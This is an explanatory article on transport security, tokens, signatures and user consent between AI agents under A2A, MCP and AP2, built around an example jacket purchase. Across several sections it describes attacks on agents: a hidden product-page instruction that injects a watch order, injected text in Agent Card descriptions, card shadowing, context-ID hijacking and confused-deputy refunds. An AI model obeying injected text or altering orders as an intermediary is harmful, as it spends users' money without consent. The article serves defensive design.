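# Transport security, signatures and user consent in communication between AI agents

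## The parties, the keys and the three questions a receiver must answer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out, by searching, filling in forms, calling other software or spending money. Agents now also pass work to other agents, which often belong to other companies. The request comes from a program that the receiver's owner does not control, on behalf of a person with whom the receiver has no direct contact, so the receiver needs a secure way to decide whether to act on it. Engineers have mostly used older web tools for this. Encrypted connections protect traffic between two machines, digital signatures tie a message's text to a key, and separate signed records preserve what a user approved.

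### Ana's jacket

Ana asks her shopping agent to buy a jacket for at most 120 euros. The shopping agent passes the job to a broker, another company's agent that specialises in clothing. The broker finds a jacket at 115 euros and sends an order to the merchant's agent. Ana is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act. The order takes two hops, from the shopping agent to the broker and from the broker to the merchant's agent.

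Before it accepts the order, the merchant's agent needs answers to three questions:

- Who is connected? (Which company's machine is at the other end of this connection?)
- Who wrote this message? (And has anyone changed it since?)
- Did Ana agree to it? (To this jacket, at this price?)

Even when every party acts honestly, the answers to the three questions can be three different parties. The broker is connected, the shopping agent wrote the order, and Ana gave her consent. Small changes to the example change one answer without changing the others.

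| What happened | Who is connected? | Who wrote the order? | Did Ana agree to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broker forwards the shopping agent's order for the 115-euro jacket | The broker | The shopping agent | Yes |
| The broker rewrites the order in the merchant's format, on the same terms | The broker | The broker | Yes |
| The broker swaps in a 180-euro jacket that earns it more commission | The broker | The broker | No |
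| A thief copies the genuine order and sends it again a week later | The thief | The shopping agent | To one jacket, not two |
| A web page tricks the shopping agent into ordering a 400-euro watch | The broker | The shopping agent | No |

The watch order has the same connection and authorship as the honest purchase, so a merchant that checks only those will ship the watch. The reformatted order can cause the opposite error, because a merchant that insists on the shopping agent's own words will turn away a sale that Ana wants.

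### The protocols and who runs them

A purchase like this one could use three protocols. A2A (Agent2Agent) lets agents find one another, hand over tasks and return results. MCP (the Model Context Protocol) connects an agent to tools and data, so Ana's shopping agent might use it to search a product database. AP2 (the Agent Payments Protocol) covers payment, and its signed mandates record what the user approved. Google Cloud and PayPal are already building shopping and merchant agents that communicate over A2A and use AP2 to authorize the payment, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

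Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces the agent-to-agent protocol to four objects. An Agent Card describes an agent, its skills, its addresses and how to log in to it. A task is a unit of work, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. Agents are opaque to their clients by design, so a client cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The merchant's agent therefore cannot inspect the broker to find out why it is requesting a jacket, and has only the request and any evidence sent with it. The role "user", which Ghumare's sample client puts on its outgoing message, is not evidence that a person wrote the text, because the label would be the same if an agent had composed it.

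All three protocols started inside single companies and have since moved to industry bodies. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024) and donated it a year later to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is a fund under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects. MCP's existing maintainers stayed in charge of the protocol (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025).

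Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's rival protocol merged into it in August 2025, and A2A's first stable version followed in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. This change was smaller than it sounds because the Linux Foundation already hosted A2A, as Trent (2026) also notes in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*.

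Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and handed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which replace passwords, on 28 April 2026. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group that is now developing the payment specifications, according to the FIDO Alliance (2026). Separate bodies therefore maintain the rules for the messages in Ana's purchase and the rules for proving that she agreed to it. The two sets of rules do not yet fully connect. For example, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves out of scope the passing of mandates from one shopping agent to another, which a broker like Ana's may need to do.

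### Hashes, keys and tokens

The evidence that a receiver can check is mostly cryptographic, and a reader needs five terms to follow it.

A *hash* is a short value computed from a text. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 256 bits. Changing 115 to 180 in the order produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash identifies a text very precisely. It doesn't show who wrote the text, because computing it takes no secret. A broker that changes the price can compute the new hash and send it with the altered order.

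A *message authentication code*, or MAC, brings in a secret. The sender and the receiver share a key k. The sender computes a tag from the key and the message m,

t = MAC(k, m),

and sends m and t together. The receiver computes the tag again from its own copy of k and compares. Someone without k cannot produce a valid tag for an altered order. But the receiver's check is the very same calculation as the sender's, so anyone who can check a MAC can also make one.

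Suppose the shopping agent, the broker and the merchant's agent all hold the same key k, and an order for 180 euros arrives with a valid tag. The merchant's agent can tell only that some holder of k produced the tag, and that could be the broker. A separate key shared by just the shopping agent and the merchant would prevent the broker from producing valid tags, but it would not help in a dispute. If Ana contests the charge, the merchant can show her bank the order and its valid tag, but this doesn't prove that her agent placed the order, since the merchant could have made the tag itself.

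A *digital signature* does away with the shared secret. The signer generates two linked keys: a private key sk, which stays secret, and a public key pk, which anyone may have. Signing and checking are different calculations:

s = Sign(sk, m)

Verify(pk, m, s) = yes or no

Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. If the shopping agent signs the order, the merchant, the bank and a court can all check the signature, and neither the broker nor the merchant can forge it. A MAC is different because any holder of the shared key can produce a valid one.

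The holder of a private key is anyone who has a copy of it, so a thief who copies the key can sign as well as its owner can. A signature also still verifies when a genuine old message is sent again, which is called replay. To prevent replay, the signed text needs something like an order number or an expiry time, and the receiver has to check it.

A public key is a long number, and a receiver can't tell from the number whose it is. The broker could give the merchant its own public key and claim that it belongs to Ana's shopping agent. The defence against this is a *certificate*, a statement signed by an issuer that the receiver already trusts. It ties a public key to a name, such as the web domain shop.example, for a limited period. A certificate doesn't show that the owner of the name is honest, because a crook can get a valid one for a domain they control.

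TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, combines these techniques. It typically uses a certificate and a signature at the start to establish which server has answered, then protects the data with keys that both ends share. Because the keys are shared, TLS has the same dispute problem as MACs. A merchant can be sure at the time of what arrived over the connection but have no evidence from it that would convince an outsider later.

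An *access token* is a credential that a client sends with its requests to show that it has permission. An authorization server issues the token, and the token's *scope* lists what the client may do with it, such as "create orders". Scopes are often coarse. For example, "create orders" covers both the 115-euro jacket and the 400-euro watch. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, while a sender-constrained token works only if the client also proves that it holds a particular private key.

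### Authentication, authorization and consent

Authentication establishes who a party is, and authorization determines what that party may do. Consent is a fact about a person, such as whether Ana agreed to this purchase.

The web has had standards for authentication and authorization for years. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. OAuth 2.0 handles delegated authorization, in which a user lets one service act for them at another, and OpenID Connect adds claims about identity. Neither was designed specifically for agents.

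Suppose that when Ana installed the shopping agent, she clicked through a screen that let it place orders from her account. From then on, the agent can prove its identity whenever it logs in, and it has permission to order. An order for the watch passes both checks, even though Ana never consented to it. Ana can also consent to a purchase that is not authorized, for example by approving the jacket on her employer's card when the employer allows only travel costs.

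For a spending limit, writing "one jacket, at most 120 euros" into the permission mostly closes the gap between authorization and consent, and AP2's mandates work along these lines. But someone has to turn Ana's request into those terms. In AP2 the shopping agent does this, and a separate screen then asks her to approve the result. If the agent has misunderstood her, the mistake goes through unless she notices it.

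AP2's introduction lists three questions of its own, which it calls authorization, authenticity and accountability. The authenticity question is whether a request reflects the user's true intent, free of errors and of "hallucinations", the false statements that language models sometimes make up. In cryptography, a message is authentic if it came unaltered from its stated sender. The order for the watch is authentic in the cryptographic sense but not in AP2's.

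People who build these systems do run into the gap. Eon, a cloud data company, moved three specialist agents of its in-house assistant behind A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that Eon's engineers found the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking, though they would choose A2A again. A specialist agent can therefore know which program is calling but not which employee wants the answer. The problem grows with more hops. Trent asks "whose token is it?" about the request that reaches the last system. In Ana's purchase, the token may well be the broker's, which would be poor evidence about Ana even if the token is valid.

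### The attackers

Whether any of these defences works depends on the attacker. Four kinds of attacker matter for Ana's purchase, and they differ mainly in which keys they hold. The usual assumption is that none of them can forge a signature or a MAC without the key.

A network eavesdropper holds no keys. It might use the same café Wi-Fi as Ana's phone to read and record unencrypted traffic, including any bearer token it can later use as its own. Encryption is a good, long-established defense against this attacker.

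An impostor has keys of its own but not the victim's. It might claim to be Ana's shopping agent, or set up a false merchant and publish an Agent Card that copies the real merchant's. It may even have a valid certificate for a name that looks almost the same as the real one, so checking certificates helps only if the receiver knows which name to expect.

A dishonest intermediary is harder to deal with because it is authorized to connect and logs in with genuine credentials. The shopping agent's encrypted connection ends at the broker and a new one begins there, so unless the agents add protection of their own, the broker can read the order and alter it before sending it on. A signature from the shopping agent would expose an altered price, but it would not show that the broker had ignored a cheaper jacket.

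The last attacker needs no keys, because it tricks the victim's agent into signing for it. In prompt injection, a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. A product page that the shopping agent reads while comparing jackets might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, to order the watch. The agent then sends that order over its own connection and signs it with its own key, so nothing is forged or intercepted.

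AP2 treats the agent itself as "a potential attacker". Under AP2, standard web security is sufficient when both parties run deterministic code, but further tamper-evident mechanisms are called for when a language model handles the communication on either side. AP2 also requires deterministic code to carry out the checks, even for a merchant whose agent is otherwise a language model. This rule makes sense because a model that had to judge whether 400 is more than 120 could be misled by the same sort of text that misled the shopping agent.

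An agent can also order the watch without an attack, by misreading Ana's request. The merchant's agent cannot distinguish this from an injection. In both cases it receives a well-formed order with a valid signature, and because A2A agents are opaque, it cannot see why the order was placed.

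## What the transport layer authenticates

When the broker's order reaches the merchant's agent, the merchant's software can check who is connected before it reads the order. It does this with the transport layer, which here means the TLS connection plus the credentials sent with each request, though networking textbooks use the term more narrowly. A2A uses ordinary web methods for both and adds no login method of its own.

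The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the rules for version 1.0 and grades them with three capitalised words. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer can depart from for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. A merchant that deals with unfamiliar agents can count only on the MUSTs, and only if the other companies follow them.

### One request, step by step

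The broker starts with the merchant's Agent Card. Every A2A server MUST make one available, usually at /.well-known/agent-card.json on its own domain. A client can also find cards through a registry or have them configured in advance. Anyone can read the public card without logging in. It lists, in order of preference, the addresses where the agent takes requests, and the broker MUST pick the first one whose format it supports.

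The card also has a securitySchemes field, which lists the ways to log in. A2A allows five: an API key (a fixed secret string), standard HTTP authentication such as a password or bearer token, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, and mutual TLS. A developer writing as kt warns in *A2A Protocol Auth, Taken Apart* that an attacker who alters the card could send the broker to a false login server. To prevent this, merchants MAY sign their cards at the signing layer.

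Next the broker needs a credential, which A2A leaves to "an out-of-band process", meaning one outside the protocol. If the card requires OAuth, someone at the broker's company normally registers the broker with the merchant's authorization server beforehand and receives a secret, which the broker later exchanges for an access token. The open-source project AGNTCY builds identity tools for agents, and its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* points out that companies have to repeat this registration for every partner and every agent. That weakens one of A2A's attractions, being able to hand work to an agent you have never dealt with.

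A draft standard called Client ID Metadata Documents would remove the need for clients to register. The client uses a web address as its identifier and publishes its public keys there for the authorization server to look up. MCP already recommends this for parties with no earlier relationship.

The broker then opens a TLS connection. Production systems MUST encrypt their traffic and SHOULD use modern settings, preferably TLS 1.3 or later. Clients SHOULD check the server's certificate against certificate authorities they trust. Requiring encryption but only recommending the certificate check is odd, because a broker that skips the check may be sending encrypted orders to an impostor. Ordinary HTTPS libraries check certificates unless a developer switches the check off, so the weak wording probably does little harm.

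The order itself, with some fields left out, looks like this:

```
POST /message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: agent.merchant.example
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
Content-Type: application/a2a+json

{"message": {"messageId": "order-7",
   "parts": [{"text": "One jacket, 115 euros, for Ana"}]}}
```

The broker has to send the credential in the Authorization header of every request. The body describes the work. Ana's name appears there only as text, so the broker could have written any name.

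The merchant's agent MUST authenticate every request, even if it has just authenticated another from the same client. It does so according to "its declared authentication requirements", but the card fields that declare them are optional. An agent whose card declares no requirements therefore seems to comply while accepting requests from anyone.

Authorization comes after that, and servers MUST check it on every operation. If the broker asks about a task, the merchant's agent MUST verify that the broker may see it, and must do so before any database lookup that could reveal whether the task exists. Otherwise a rival could try task IDs and learn about other people's orders. The owner of each agent decides whether to set access boundaries by user, role, company or something else.

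According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a client needs one of two OAuth scopes to cancel a task and one of the same two to set up notifications, so scopes alone do not separate the two operations. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released* lists read authorization for referenced tasks among the release's breaking changes, which suggests that earlier versions handled it more loosely.

A server may also have trouble telling what it is supposed to authorize. An Agent Card can list the scopes that each skill needs, but as AGNTCY notes, a request has no field that names the skill. Suppose the merchant lets the broker ask about stock but not place orders. The merchant's agent has to work out from the message which of the two the broker wants, and the language model often makes that decision. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client declares the operation, provided that a declaration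 can only narrow what the client may do. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, found another gap, in the context IDs that group related tasks into one conversation. A task belongs to the client that created it, but A2A defines no owner for a context. Another client that learns the ID of the broker's conversation can start its own task inside it and receive answers that draw on the broker's history. The specification tells servers to limit access to "tasks and other resources", which a careful developer would take to include contexts. But its specific checks all concern tasks, so a less careful developer could easily overlook contexts.

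### What TLS and the token establish

At the start of a TLS connection, the server sends its certificate and signs a value computed from the messages exchanged so far, which include fresh random numbers from both sides. The broker checks the name and issuer on the certificate, then uses its public key to check the signature. An attacker can't reuse a recording of an old connection because the random numbers will be different. Each later piece of data carries a tag, made with the shared keys, that lets the receiver detect any change.

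The broker has now verified that the other end holds the private key for merchant.example, but not that merchant.example is the intended shop or that the shop will send the jacket.

The merchant has learned nothing about the broker from this, because in ordinary TLS only the server presents a certificate. Mutual TLS requires the client to present one too and prove that it holds the matching private key. According to the documentation for Certified, a Python library that can put an A2A server behind mutual TLS, the TLS software drops the connection of a client without an accepted certificate before the agent's own code receives anything. This helps against prompt injection from strangers, since the model never sees their text, but not when the text comes from a known partner. If a client connects but lacks a further permission token, the server can identify it but won't carry out its requests.

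A client certificate generally identifies a company or a machine, so it is no help in finding out about Ana. An OAuth token can be, depending on how the client got it:

- In the *client credentials* flow, the broker logs in as itself, and the token identifies only the broker.
- In the *authorization code* flow, Ana signs in at the authorization server and approves a list of scopes, and the resulting token represents her account.

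The merchant learns from the second kind of token that somebody signed in as Ana and approved those scopes, perhaps months ago. kt recommends this kind when a person delegates work and the first kind when agents communicate with no person involved. In Ana's purchase, the merchant would probably receive the first kind, because Ana has no account with the merchant and may never have heard of the broker.

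Archestra's *The A2A protocol in 5 bullet points* warns developers not to confuse the caller's identity with the powers of the agent it calls. If the merchant's agent can issue refunds, a caller with a valid token but no right to a refund might persuade it to issue one. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with strong permissions uses them for someone who lacks them. The merchant can prevent it by checking the caller's permissions again at the point where the refund happens.

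### Stealing a token

Suppose the broker's software writes its requests to a debugging log, token included, and a thief gets hold of the log.

If the broker uses bearer tokens, the thief only has to open its own TLS connection to the merchant and copy the token into the Authorization header. The connection succeeds because the merchant does not ask for a client certificate. The token is genuine and has not expired, so the merchant's agent treats the thief as the broker. The thief can place orders and cancel the broker's tasks until the token expires or someone revokes it.

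A2A sets no maximum lifetime for a token. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025), which predates version 1.0 of the protocol, describes A2A tokens that stay valid for hours and would let a thief repeat a hotel booking many times. Version 1.0 recommends but does not require that agents rotate their credentials and provide a way to revoke them.

Sender-constrained tokens are a defence against this kind of theft. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a version that works inside ordinary HTTP requests. The broker generates a private key sk and a public key pk. When it asks for a token, it sends pk along with a signature that proves it holds sk. The authorization server then puts a hash of the public key into the token:

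h = SHA-256(pk)

With each request to the merchant, the broker sends the token and a newly signed proof:

p = Sign(sk, [HTTP method, address, time, unique ID, SHA-256(token)])

The proof includes pk. The merchant's agent checks the signature, then checks that pk matches the hash h in the token, that the proof contains the hash of this token and the method and address of the current request, and that the proof's time is recent. It can also store the unique IDs and reject any that repeat.

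The thief's log now contains a token and some used proofs. Without sk the thief can't make a new proof, and the old ones soon expire. If the merchant doesn't track the IDs, the thief could still replay a proof that is only seconds old.

DPoP's signed proof also does not cover the body of the request. Anyone who can read and change the request where it is unencrypted could keep the token and proof and replace Ana's 115-euro jacket with the 180-euro one. In JSON-RPC, one of A2A's three message formats, the client sends every operation to the same address with the same HTTP method, so a proof that the broker made for a status query would also match an order. Preventing this requires a signature on the order itself.

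*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes the alternative, which ties the token to the client's TLS certificate. The authorization server puts a hash of the broker's certificate into the token, and the merchant compares it with the certificate on the current connection. A thief with the log can present the broker's token but can't open a connection as the broker without the private key. This method needs no separate proof for each request, but every client needs a certificate, and the software that checks the token has to know which certificate the client used.

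Both methods fail if the thief copies the private key. An agent that runs code or reads files can leak its own key, for example after a prompt injection. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the key in a separate program outside the agent's sandbox and protecting it with the computer's security chip. That program signs only for processes it launched. In the cloud, a key service releases keys only after verifying the software the agent is running in. An attacker who controls the agent might still get requests signed during the break-in, but could not copy the key.

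A2A requires none of this. A card can specify mutual TLS, and it can specify DPoP as the HTTP authentication scheme. But merchants can also accept plain bearer tokens, which the sample requests in the A2A Protocol specification use throughout.

### Where the protection ends

TLS protects data between the two programs that hold the connection's keys, and one of these is often not the agent. Many companies place a proxy in front of their servers that decrypts incoming traffic, inspects it and passes it on. Affinidi's *A2A protocol* documents a gateway that does this for agents. It reads each A2A message, applies the company's policies and inserts a signed credential before forwarding it. This is a legitimate service, but the merchant's agent has to trust the gateway about both the sender and the content. Even with mutual TLS, the broker's certificate reaches only the gateway, which must pass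 on the details in a header. The agent must then make sure that nobody else can send it the same header.

The next hop is harder because the broker logs in to the merchant with its own credentials. Lotfi and colleagues explain that each agent can then identify only its immediate caller. Even with perfect TLS on both hops, the merchant could not tell that the order began with Ana. The broker could forward the shopping agent's token, but forwarding a bearer token is risky because any agent that receives it can use it. The merchant would reject a sender-constrained token because the broker does not have the shopping agent's key.

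TLS also leaves no evidence that would convince an outsider after the connection closes. A saved DPoP proof is slightly better because its signature can still be verified. It shows that the holder of the broker's key made a request to a particular address at a particular time, but not what the broker ordered.

A2A lets a client receive updates on a task through a stream, a single request that the server keeps answering. The server authenticates the client when the stream opens. Lotfi and colleagues found no rule that requires the server to stop sending updates if someone later revokes the client's access, so it can keep sending them to a client that the merchant no longer trusts.

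### The case for reusing web standards

A2A's designers chose this arrangement deliberately. A2A Protocol's 2025 guide *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* already included the rule that message bodies carry no information about user or client identity.

kt gives three reasons for the rule. Anyone can write "admin" in a message body, whereas a token in the header comes from an issuer that the server can verify. Existing gateways know how to check headers without reading the message. And if identity appeared in both places, the two could disagree. The first reason is weaker than it looks, since a body can carry a signed token as easily as a header can. The second is strong. A company that already runs a login system and a gateway can put an A2A agent behind them without writing new security code, which is where many mistakes happen. Archestra makes a similar point from experience: its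 A2A endpoint accepts the same tokens as its MCP gateway, and a new credential format for every protocol would leave each integration with several secrets to manage.

*AI-Auth* (2026), a draft at the internet standards body IETF, takes the same approach. It aims to authenticate agents with OAuth and related standards instead of defining new protocols, and to identify what those standards are missing.

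The critics' main complaint is about how A2A passes on the user's identity. Even when Lotfi and colleagues assume that every agent follows every MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard, the user's identity disappears at the second hop. A dishonest intermediate agent can exploit this to collect credentials that users supply when an agent asks for more authorization partway through a task. The researchers want A2A to define a signed record of the user and the agents involved that travels with the request. They also want credentials that work only at the intended server and only for the intended client, using DPoP or mutual TLS. They have reported the problem to the maintainers, who are working with them on a fix.

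*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) classes A2A's weaknesses in delegation and credential lifetimes as hardening gaps, not breaches of the protocol, because the specification omits the relevant requirements or makes them optional. This is fair to developers, who have broken no rule, but it doesn't help a merchant who receives an anonymous order.

The critics' remedies are existing OAuth standards, so the two sides disagree only about whether A2A should make any of them compulsory. Leaving them optional works well enough between two companies with a contract, because they can agree to use DPoP and short-lived tokens. For longer chains, the critics have the better argument, because Ana's identity reaches the merchant only if every company's agent along the way passes it on in a form the next one understands.

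For a single hop, the layer provides the following:

| Property | Who benefits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The server controls the domain name that the client asked for | The client | The client checks the certificate and has the right name; certificate authorities issue certificates only to the real owner |
| Outsiders on the network cannot read or alter the traffic | Both sides | Modern TLS, and trust in any proxy that decrypts the traffic |
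| The client holds a known private key | The server | Mutual TLS, and nobody has copied the key |
| The request comes from the client that obtained the token | The server | For a bearer token, that nobody has stolen it; for a sender-constrained token, that nobody has stolen the key |
| A user signed in and approved the token's scopes | The server | A login flow that involves the user, and an honest issuer |
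| One client cannot read or cancel another's tasks | Every client of that server | The server's owner has set the access rules correctly and the software applies them to every operation |

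## What signatures on cards and messages add

TLS protects Ana's order only between two machines, so someone could change the price at the broker or a gateway, and the connections on both sides would still look secure.

Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark described this problem in 1984 in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, with an example from MIT. A network there checked data for errors on every link between its gateways, so programmers assumed that files would arrive intact. But one gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data in memory, where the link checks didn't apply. This corrupted source files of an operating system, and the owners had to repair them by checking them against old printouts. Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued that only the programs at the two ends can fully check a transfer, and that checks along the way are worth having mainly for performance.

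The shopping agent's signature is an end-to-end check, because the merchant can verify it whatever happened to the order on the way. But it is debatable which parties count as the ends. If Ana is one of them, her agent is an intermediary, and its signature is not enough for an end-to-end check.

In the 2000s, companies that exchanged XML messages chose between securing the connection with HTTPS and securing the message itself with WS-Security, a 2004 standard for signing and encrypting parts of a document. WS-Security protected messages across any number of intermediaries, but it was complicated and easy to get wrong. In an attack called signature wrapping, the attacker moves the signed part of the document to a place the application ignores and puts a forgery where the application reads. The signature check passes because it finds the genuine part, but the application acts on the forgery.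 Most web developers settled for HTTPS and tokens, and A2A followed the same approach.

Newer designs, such as the one that Backman, Richer and Sporny set out in *HTTP Message Signatures*, sign messages again in simpler formats. In Ana's purchase, companies might want to sign three things, which have to stay valid for very different lengths of time:

- The merchant's *Agent Card* is the same for every reader and may stay in use for months.
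- The broker's *request* is for one receiver, which should accept it once, within a minute or so.
- A *stored statement*, such as the order itself or a receipt, has to make sense to a bank or a court that took no part in the exchange, perhaps a year later.

### Signed Agent Cards

A signature covers exact bytes, and software often changes the bytes of a JSON file without changing its meaning. These two fragments of a card are equivalent, but they have different hashes:

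```
{"name": "Merchant", "skills": []}
{"skills":[],"name":"Merchant"}
```

Both sides therefore convert the card to one standard form before they sign or check it, a step called canonicalization. Under the A2A Protocol specification, the signer first removes the card's own signatures field and most fields that hold default values. It then applies the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts fields by name, removes unnecessary spaces and sets one way to write numbers and strings. Both fragments become {"name":"Merchant","skills":[]}.

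The signature itself uses a common format called JSON Web Signature (JWS). Let P be the canonical card and H a short header that contains the signing algorithm and a key ID. B64 is an encoding that writes any bytes as plain letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The merchant computes

s = Sign(sk, B64(H) + "." + B64(P))

and adds H and s to the card. The broker rebuilds P from the card it received and computes

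Verify(pk, B64(H) + "." + B64(P), s) = yes or no

The rule about default values is easy to get wrong. If the merchant explicitly states that its agent does not stream updates, the signed text includes that field, but if the merchant never set the field, the signed text must omit it. A client library that fills in missing fields when reading a genuine card will reject it unless the library removes them before checking the signature.

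The broker also has to decide whose key pk is. Suppose an attacker copies the merchant's card into a registry and changes only the address for orders, an attack that Ghumare calls shadowing. The merchant's signature no longer matches the altered card, but the attacker can replace it with one made with its own key and point the header's optional jku field, which gives the public key's address, to its own server. The new signature verifies, so the broker notices the change only if it already knows which key or domain to expect.

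Checking a signature mathematically is a small part of the client's job. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post from a gateway vendor, lists what else the client needs: a policy on which issuers to accept, where to get their keys, which algorithms to allow, and what to do when someone revokes a key or a card. A2A leaves most of this to the client, but it forbids the use of expired or revoked keys and lets a card carry several signatures so that a publisher can change keys gradually.

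When the broker downloads the card and the key from merchant.example over HTTPS, the card's signature adds little, because an attacker who controls that web server can replace both. The signature is more useful when the card comes from a registry or a cache, or when the broker stored the merchant's key earlier. Even then, an attacker can serve an old card with a retired address for as long as the broker trusts the key, because A2A doesn't require a date in the signature.

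A signature also doesn't make the card's text safe for a language model to read. Ghumare mentions cards whose descriptions or example prompts contain prompt injections, and a malicious publisher can sign such a card like any other.

Signing is optional in A2A 1.0, and verifying a signature before trusting a card is recommended (SHOULD) but not required. AG2, a framework for building agents, has separate settings for signing and verification, and developers have to switch on each one, according to its *Card Signing* documentation. Ghumare notes that the Python and JavaScript libraries for A2A already include the necessary functions, and would prioritize client verification over any other security work.

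### A signed request, field by field

For requests, the main standard is HTTP Message Signatures, also known as RFC 9421, which is a Proposed Standard of the IETF. The broker picks the parts of the request to protect and writes them, one per line, into a text called the signature base. For the order to the merchant, it could look like this, with long values shortened:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": agent.merchant.example
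"@path": /message:send
"content-digest": sha-256=:X48E9q...:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
   "content-digest");created=1796464800;expires=1796464860;
   nonce="k7Qz81";keyid="broker-key-1"
```

The content digest is a hash of the request's body, which contains the order. The last line lists the protected parts and adds the time, an expiry one minute later, a key ID and a *nonce*, a value that the sender uses only once. Call this text M, the broker's private key Ks and the matching public key Kv. Then

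HTTP_SIGN(M, Ks) → S

HTTP_VERIFY(M, Kv, S) → true or false

The broker sends S and the last line of M in two headers. The merchant rebuilds the rest of M from the request that arrived. The signature therefore stays valid after many changes that proxies legitimately make, such as reordering headers or converting between versions of HTTP.

Each field blocks a different attack:

| Field | Where it is in M | Attack that succeeds without it |
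|---|---|---|
| Sender | keyid | An impostor signs an order with its own key, and the merchant charges the broker, whose name is in the unsigned text |
| Receiver | @authority | A dishonest merchant passes the order to a second shop, which ships another jacket |
| Operation | @method and @path | A thief turns the broker's request to view a task into a request to cancel it |
| Time | created and expires | A thief keeps the order and sends it a year later, when the merchant has deleted its list of old nonces |
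| Nonce | nonce | A thief sends the order again within the minute, and Ana gets two jackets |
| Content | content-digest | Someone at a gateway swaps in the 180-euro jacket |

DPoP, the signed proof that accompanies a sender-constrained token, leaves out the content, so a signature of this kind closes the gap.

But the merchant has to do more than run HTTP_VERIFY. The signer chooses which fields to cover, and a signature that covers none of them is valid for any message. RFC 9421 therefore requires each application to specify which fields are mandatory. The merchant must check that they are all present, that the key belongs to the broker, that the timestamp is valid and that the nonce is new. It must also hash the body and compare the result with the signed digest. Otherwise an attacker can replace the body and leave the digest unchanged, a new form of signature wrapping.

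The merchant has to store each nonce until its request expires so that it can recognise a repeat. A short expiry keeps the list of stored nonces small. If the merchant runs several servers, they have to share the list, or a thief can send one copy of the order to each. The merchant can instead choose a fresh nonce itself and ask the broker to sign again with it. A thief with only a recording can't produce that signature, but the exchange takes longer.

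Nonces do not prevent duplicate orders when a broker retries legitimately. If the connection drops before the merchant's answer arrives, the broker can't tell whether the order went through. It may sign the order again with a new nonce, and the merchant may ship two jackets. To avoid this, the order needs a number that stays the same on every attempt.

RFC 9421 (Backman et al.) describes several ways a careful design can fail in practice. One arises because the standard also allows message authentication codes (MACs), which it likewise calls signatures. If the merchant's software uses whichever algorithm the request names, an attacker can name a MAC algorithm and compute the tag with the broker's public key as the secret. The software then checks the tag with the key it has on file for the broker, which is that same public key, and the tag matches. Merchants can prevent this by fixing the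 algorithm for each key in advance.

Signatures also give no protection if the receiving software doesn't check them. Such software accepts every genuine order, so tests that use only genuine orders won't reveal the mistake. Engineers may also be tempted to turn the check off when a proxy keeps breaking valid signatures, for example by compressing the message body.

*Message Signatures*, part of the commerce protocol UCP, applies RFC 9421 to purchases. UCP uses the signatures to protect against impersonation, tampering, replay and the reuse of a signed message at a different address or with a different method.

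The merchant can verify the shopping agent's order only if the shopping agent signs the order as a separate object and the broker forwards it unchanged. The shopping agent's signature on its request to the broker is not enough, because it covers the broker's address and fails if the broker copies it onto a new request. If the merchant needs another format, the broker can attach the signed original to its own version. The merchant then has to compare the two, because otherwise it might verify the original order for 115 euros and charge the 180 euros in the broker's version.

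### Web Bot Auth and the Agent Network Protocol

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) applies RFC 9421 to a simpler problem, letting websites recognise automated visitors. The scheme is known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major work at Cloudflare and Google, and an IETF working group has adopted the scheme as a draft, dated 1 September 2026.

An agent publishes its public keys at a web address and puts that address in a header called Signature-Agent. When the merchant first sees the address, it downloads the keys, checks the signature and keeps the keys for later visits. A2A's usual OAuth registration requires an earlier relationship between the two sides, but this method does not. The merchant must look up the address and the key together. If it looks up the key alone, an agent whose key it already knows can put another agent's address in the header and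 impersonate that agent.

The signature has to cover the site's address, the Signature-Agent entry, a creation time and an expiry, which Meunier and Major recommend setting no more than 24 hours ahead. It doesn't have to cover the method, the path or the body, and a nonce is optional. Anyone who obtains such a minimal signature can attach it to any request to the same site until it expires, so it is effectively a bearer token for that site. The draft acknowledges this. Most automated traffic only reads pages, and requiring a digest of the body would force agents to hold each request body in memory before sending it. Leaving these fields optional is reasonable for a search crawler, but a merchant that takes orders should require them.

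According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. There is also no revocation mechanism. An agent can remove a stolen key from its list, but a merchant that has stored the old list will accept the key until it downloads the list again.

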